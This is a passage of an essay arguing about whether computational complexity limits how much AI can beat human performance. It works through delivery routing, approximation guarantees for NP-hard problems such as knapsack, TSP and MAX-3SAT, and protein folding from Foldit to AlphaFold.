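For deliveries, the machine saves 8%, and a perfect planner could save only 9%. In the contest, the same difference in length decides who wins the whole prize. In chess and Go, a small edge on each move also adds up to almost certain victory.

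A small improvement can matter a great deal or very little, depending on whether it crosses a threshold. If the van had a range of 120 km, both tours would get it home, and the shorter one would save only a little electricity.

A proof must cover every case, so getting close isn't enough. For example, a chip maker uses a satisfiability solver to check that no input makes a circuit fail. Testing 99.9% of the inputs might uncover faults, but it can't prove there are none.

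Even proportional savings can matter a lot to a firm with thin margins. Branwen argues that a shipping company could gain a major advantage by removing the last 1 to 2% of inefficiency from its planning, but gives no documented case. A hypothetical haulier has revenue of €100 million, profit of €4 million and driving costs of €30 million. Routes that are 8% shorter would save it €2.4 million, which would cut total costs by only 2.5% but raise profit by 60%. It would probably not keep all of the extra profit for long, because rivals with the same software could cut their prices.

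### Where the ceiling is real

The ceiling argument holds for solution quality on large tours. According to Branwen, by 2007 programs had come within 0.0474% of the optimal tour through 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world. Their tour is about 7.5 million km long, so no intelligence could shorten it by more than about 3,600 km. Wherever experts with good software are already within 1% of the optimum, nobody can improve on their solutions by more than 1%.

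In 2016 the delivery company UPS expected its ORION route-planning software to save about 100 million miles and $300 to $400 million a year once the software planned all 55,000 of the company's US routes. That is about seven miles per route per working day, and roughly half a per cent of the company's revenue of about $60 billion. The estimate is UPS's own, and it compares ORION with routes that already drew on drivers' experience and older planning tools, so it measures an improvement over skilled people with some technical help.

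These savings are large in dollars but small as a share of the business, like the 0.7% of computing resources that Google recovered with AlphaEvolve's rule. If ORION's routes were already within 1% of the optimum, a perfect planner could remove at most another 1% of the driving.

However, this limit applies only to the problem as the planner wrote it. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest to predict the routes that experienced drivers choose. These often differ from the shortest planned routes because drivers know about parking, traffic and customers. The planner's optimal route may therefore work poorly in practice, and an AI system could improve on it by learning what the drivers know.

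An AI could also change the problem. Branwen's example is a warehouse that puts markers on the floor so that its robots know where they are, which is easier than giving them human vision. Likewise, a delivery company that moves a depot or sends parcels to shared lockers might save far more than 1% of its driving, even if its old routes were within 1% of the optimum.

### The size at which people and computers struggle

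Many everyday instances of NP-hard problems are too small for complexity theory to matter. For example, a phone could check all 8!/2 = 20,160 round trips from home through eight errands around town in a fraction of a second, although the forum post says that finding out whether a better route exists takes exponential time. The post counts over three million routes for ten destinations, which is still a small number for a computer.

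In the comments, the post's author mostly accepts Branwen's objections and calls complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances". Another commenter notes that a language model does not have to reason through a packing problem, since it can recognise the problem type and run a solver.

Computing an exact solution becomes impractical for tours through many thousands of cities, but nobody has shown that people find near-optimal tours at that size. The largest maps in the experiments on human tours had fewer than 200 points. The ceiling argument therefore combines human results on small maps with the limits of computers on much larger ones.

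Large practical problems also involve decisions that small maps leave out, such as which driver serves which stops. Suppose a square city has 2,400 stops, and a dispatcher gives 24 of them to each of 100 drivers. If the dispatcher assigns the stops at random, every driver has to cross the whole city. If each driver instead gets one of 100 equal squares, each a tenth as wide as the city, each tour is only about a tenth as long, apart from the trips to and from the depot. Under both plans, every driver could take the shortest tour through their own stops, so every tour would have an optimality gap of zero, even though the random plan requires about ten times as much driving between stops.

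People's gap to the optimum on a single 24-city map doesn't show how well they divide thousands of stops between drivers, though no sensible dispatcher would assign the stops at random.

### A problem that suits human sight

The TSP on a map also suits people unusually well, because they can see the outline and clusters of the cities at a glance. A table of the 276 distances between 24 cities is enough to determine the shortest tour, but hardly anyone could work out a good tour from it.

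Some practical TSPs come only as such a table. A paint shop, for instance, may have to clean its equipment between colours, and the cleaning time depends on which colour follows which. The best order of jobs is then the shortest tour through "cities" that have no positions on a map, so people would probably have to rely on something like the nearest-neighbour rule.

The 3SAT results also suggest that tours are a special case, since researchers had to reduce the problems to five variables before people were about as accurate as on 20-city maps.

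### How closely a fast method can approach the optimum

NP-hard problems also differ in how good a solution a polynomial-time method can guarantee. The table assumes that P is not equal to NP.

| Problem | Best guarantee for every instance |
|---|---|
| Knapsack | within any chosen percentage of the optimum |
| TSP on a flat map | within any chosen percentage of the optimum |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the optimum |
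| TSP with arbitrary distances | no fixed factor |
| Graph colouring | hardly better than a different colour for every node |

For knapsacks, the guarantee comes from rounding. Suppose there are n items, each of which fits in the knapsack by itself, and the most valuable is worth M. To get within a fraction ε of the best value, the algorithm rounds each item's value down to a multiple of ε × M/n. Each item loses less than ε × M/n, so a whole set loses less than ε × M. The best set is worth at least M, since the most valuable item fits by itself. The best set after rounding is therefore within a fraction ε of the optimum.

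Rounding leaves at most about n²/ε possible total values, so dynamic programming can find the best set for the rounded values with a table of about n³/ε entries. For 100 items and an error of at most 1%, the table has about 100 million entries, which a computer can fill in about a second. Halving the permitted error only doubles the size of the table.

For tours on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found methods with the same kind of guarantee in 1996. Arora's method divides the map into nested squares, lets the tour cross their borders only near certain fixed points, and builds the tour from the best partial routes. The running time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks, so practical programs use heuristics instead, which have weaker guarantees but usually find better tours.

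The goal in MAX-3SAT is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a 3SAT formula as possible. If every clause has three different variables, random guessing satisfies 7/8 of them (87.5%) on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share above 7/8, such as 88%, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

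Unless P = NP, no fast method for the TSP with arbitrary distances can guarantee a tour within a fixed factor of the optimum. Suppose some pairs among n cities have a direct road between them. Deciding whether a round trip through all the cities can keep to these roads is NP-hard. We can turn this question into a TSP by setting the distance to 1 for each pair with a road and 1,000 × n for every other pair. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n, and any tour that leaves the roads is more than 1,000 times as long. A fast method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the optimum would therefore answer the NP-hard question. The same argument works for any other fixed factor.

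Graph colouring is about as hard to approximate. Giving each of a graph's n nodes its own colour uses at most n times the minimum number of colours. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a colouring within even n^0.99 times the minimum.

### What the guarantees mean for ordinary instances

All these results concern the worst case, and a method with a poor guarantee may still do well on nearly every instance that people care about. For example, Sartaj Sahni showed in 1975 that the knapsack method behind Sahni-k, with up to k starting items, always reaches at least k/(k + 1) of the best value. With one starting item the guarantee is only 50%, but the method reached 98% on the ten-item knapsack discussed earlier.

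The difference between guaranteed and practical performance is even larger for satisfiability. No fast method can guarantee much more than random guessing, yet solvers routinely satisfy every clause of enormous formulas from practical tasks by exploiting their structure. Even on random formulas near the threshold between solvable and unsolvable, a simple program that changes one variable at a time usually satisfies all but a few per cent of the clauses.

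Sceptics of language models face the same difficulty. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restates their arguments in terms of complexity theory and finds that even the precise ones are far from proof, partly because worst-case results do not account for average cases.

The theory supports Walsh's claim that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems, at least on their worst instances and if P is not equal to NP. But it gives no reason to think that people and machines do equally badly on them. There is little room to improve on human performance where people easily get close to the optimum, but where they can't, they may be far from it, and a better heuristic could gain much more. The problems that are hardest to approximate are therefore poor examples of tasks on which AI could do only slightly better than people.

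### Proteins: from Foldit to AlphaFold

Naam also cited protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which biologists want to predict from the sequence of amino acids. In one simplified model, each amino acid sits on a point of a grid and either repels water or does not. The best fold puts as many of the water-repelling amino acids as possible next to each other. In 1998 two teams proved that finding this fold is NP-hard. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions relative to the one before, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes.

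People proved useful at predicting the structures of real proteins. In 2008, researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, a computer game in which players pull and twist a protein to improve its score. In a 2010 study, the best players matched or beat the leading program, Rosetta, on most of ten puzzles whose solutions were not yet public. A year later, players took about three weeks to model a viral enzyme whose structure scientists had failed to determine for over a decade. The model was accurate enough for researchers to work out the structure from their X-ray data.

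In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a blind test in which teams predicted protein structures that other scientists had determined but not yet published. Its median error in the position of the backbone was about 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape with a neural network that learned from about 170,000 known structures, rather than by searching through the possible shapes for the best one. It also compares the protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a compensating mutation in the other. These paired mutations show which parts of the chain lie close together, and the network has learned to work out the complete shape from them.

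This does not contradict the proofs of NP-hardness, which cover every possible chain in the simplified model. Natural proteins are a special selection, because evolution has mostly kept chains that fold reliably, many of them in less than a second. AlphaFold exploits what these proteins have in common. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives and often misses how a single mutation changes the shape.

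Foldit's players and AlphaFold did not compete on the same puzzles, and AlphaFold had access to far more data than any person could remember, so the comparison can't separate better reasoning from more knowledge. But an estimate of how far Foldit's players could be surpassed, based on how much faster a computer could search, would have left out most of the later improvement, which came from learning how natural proteins fold.
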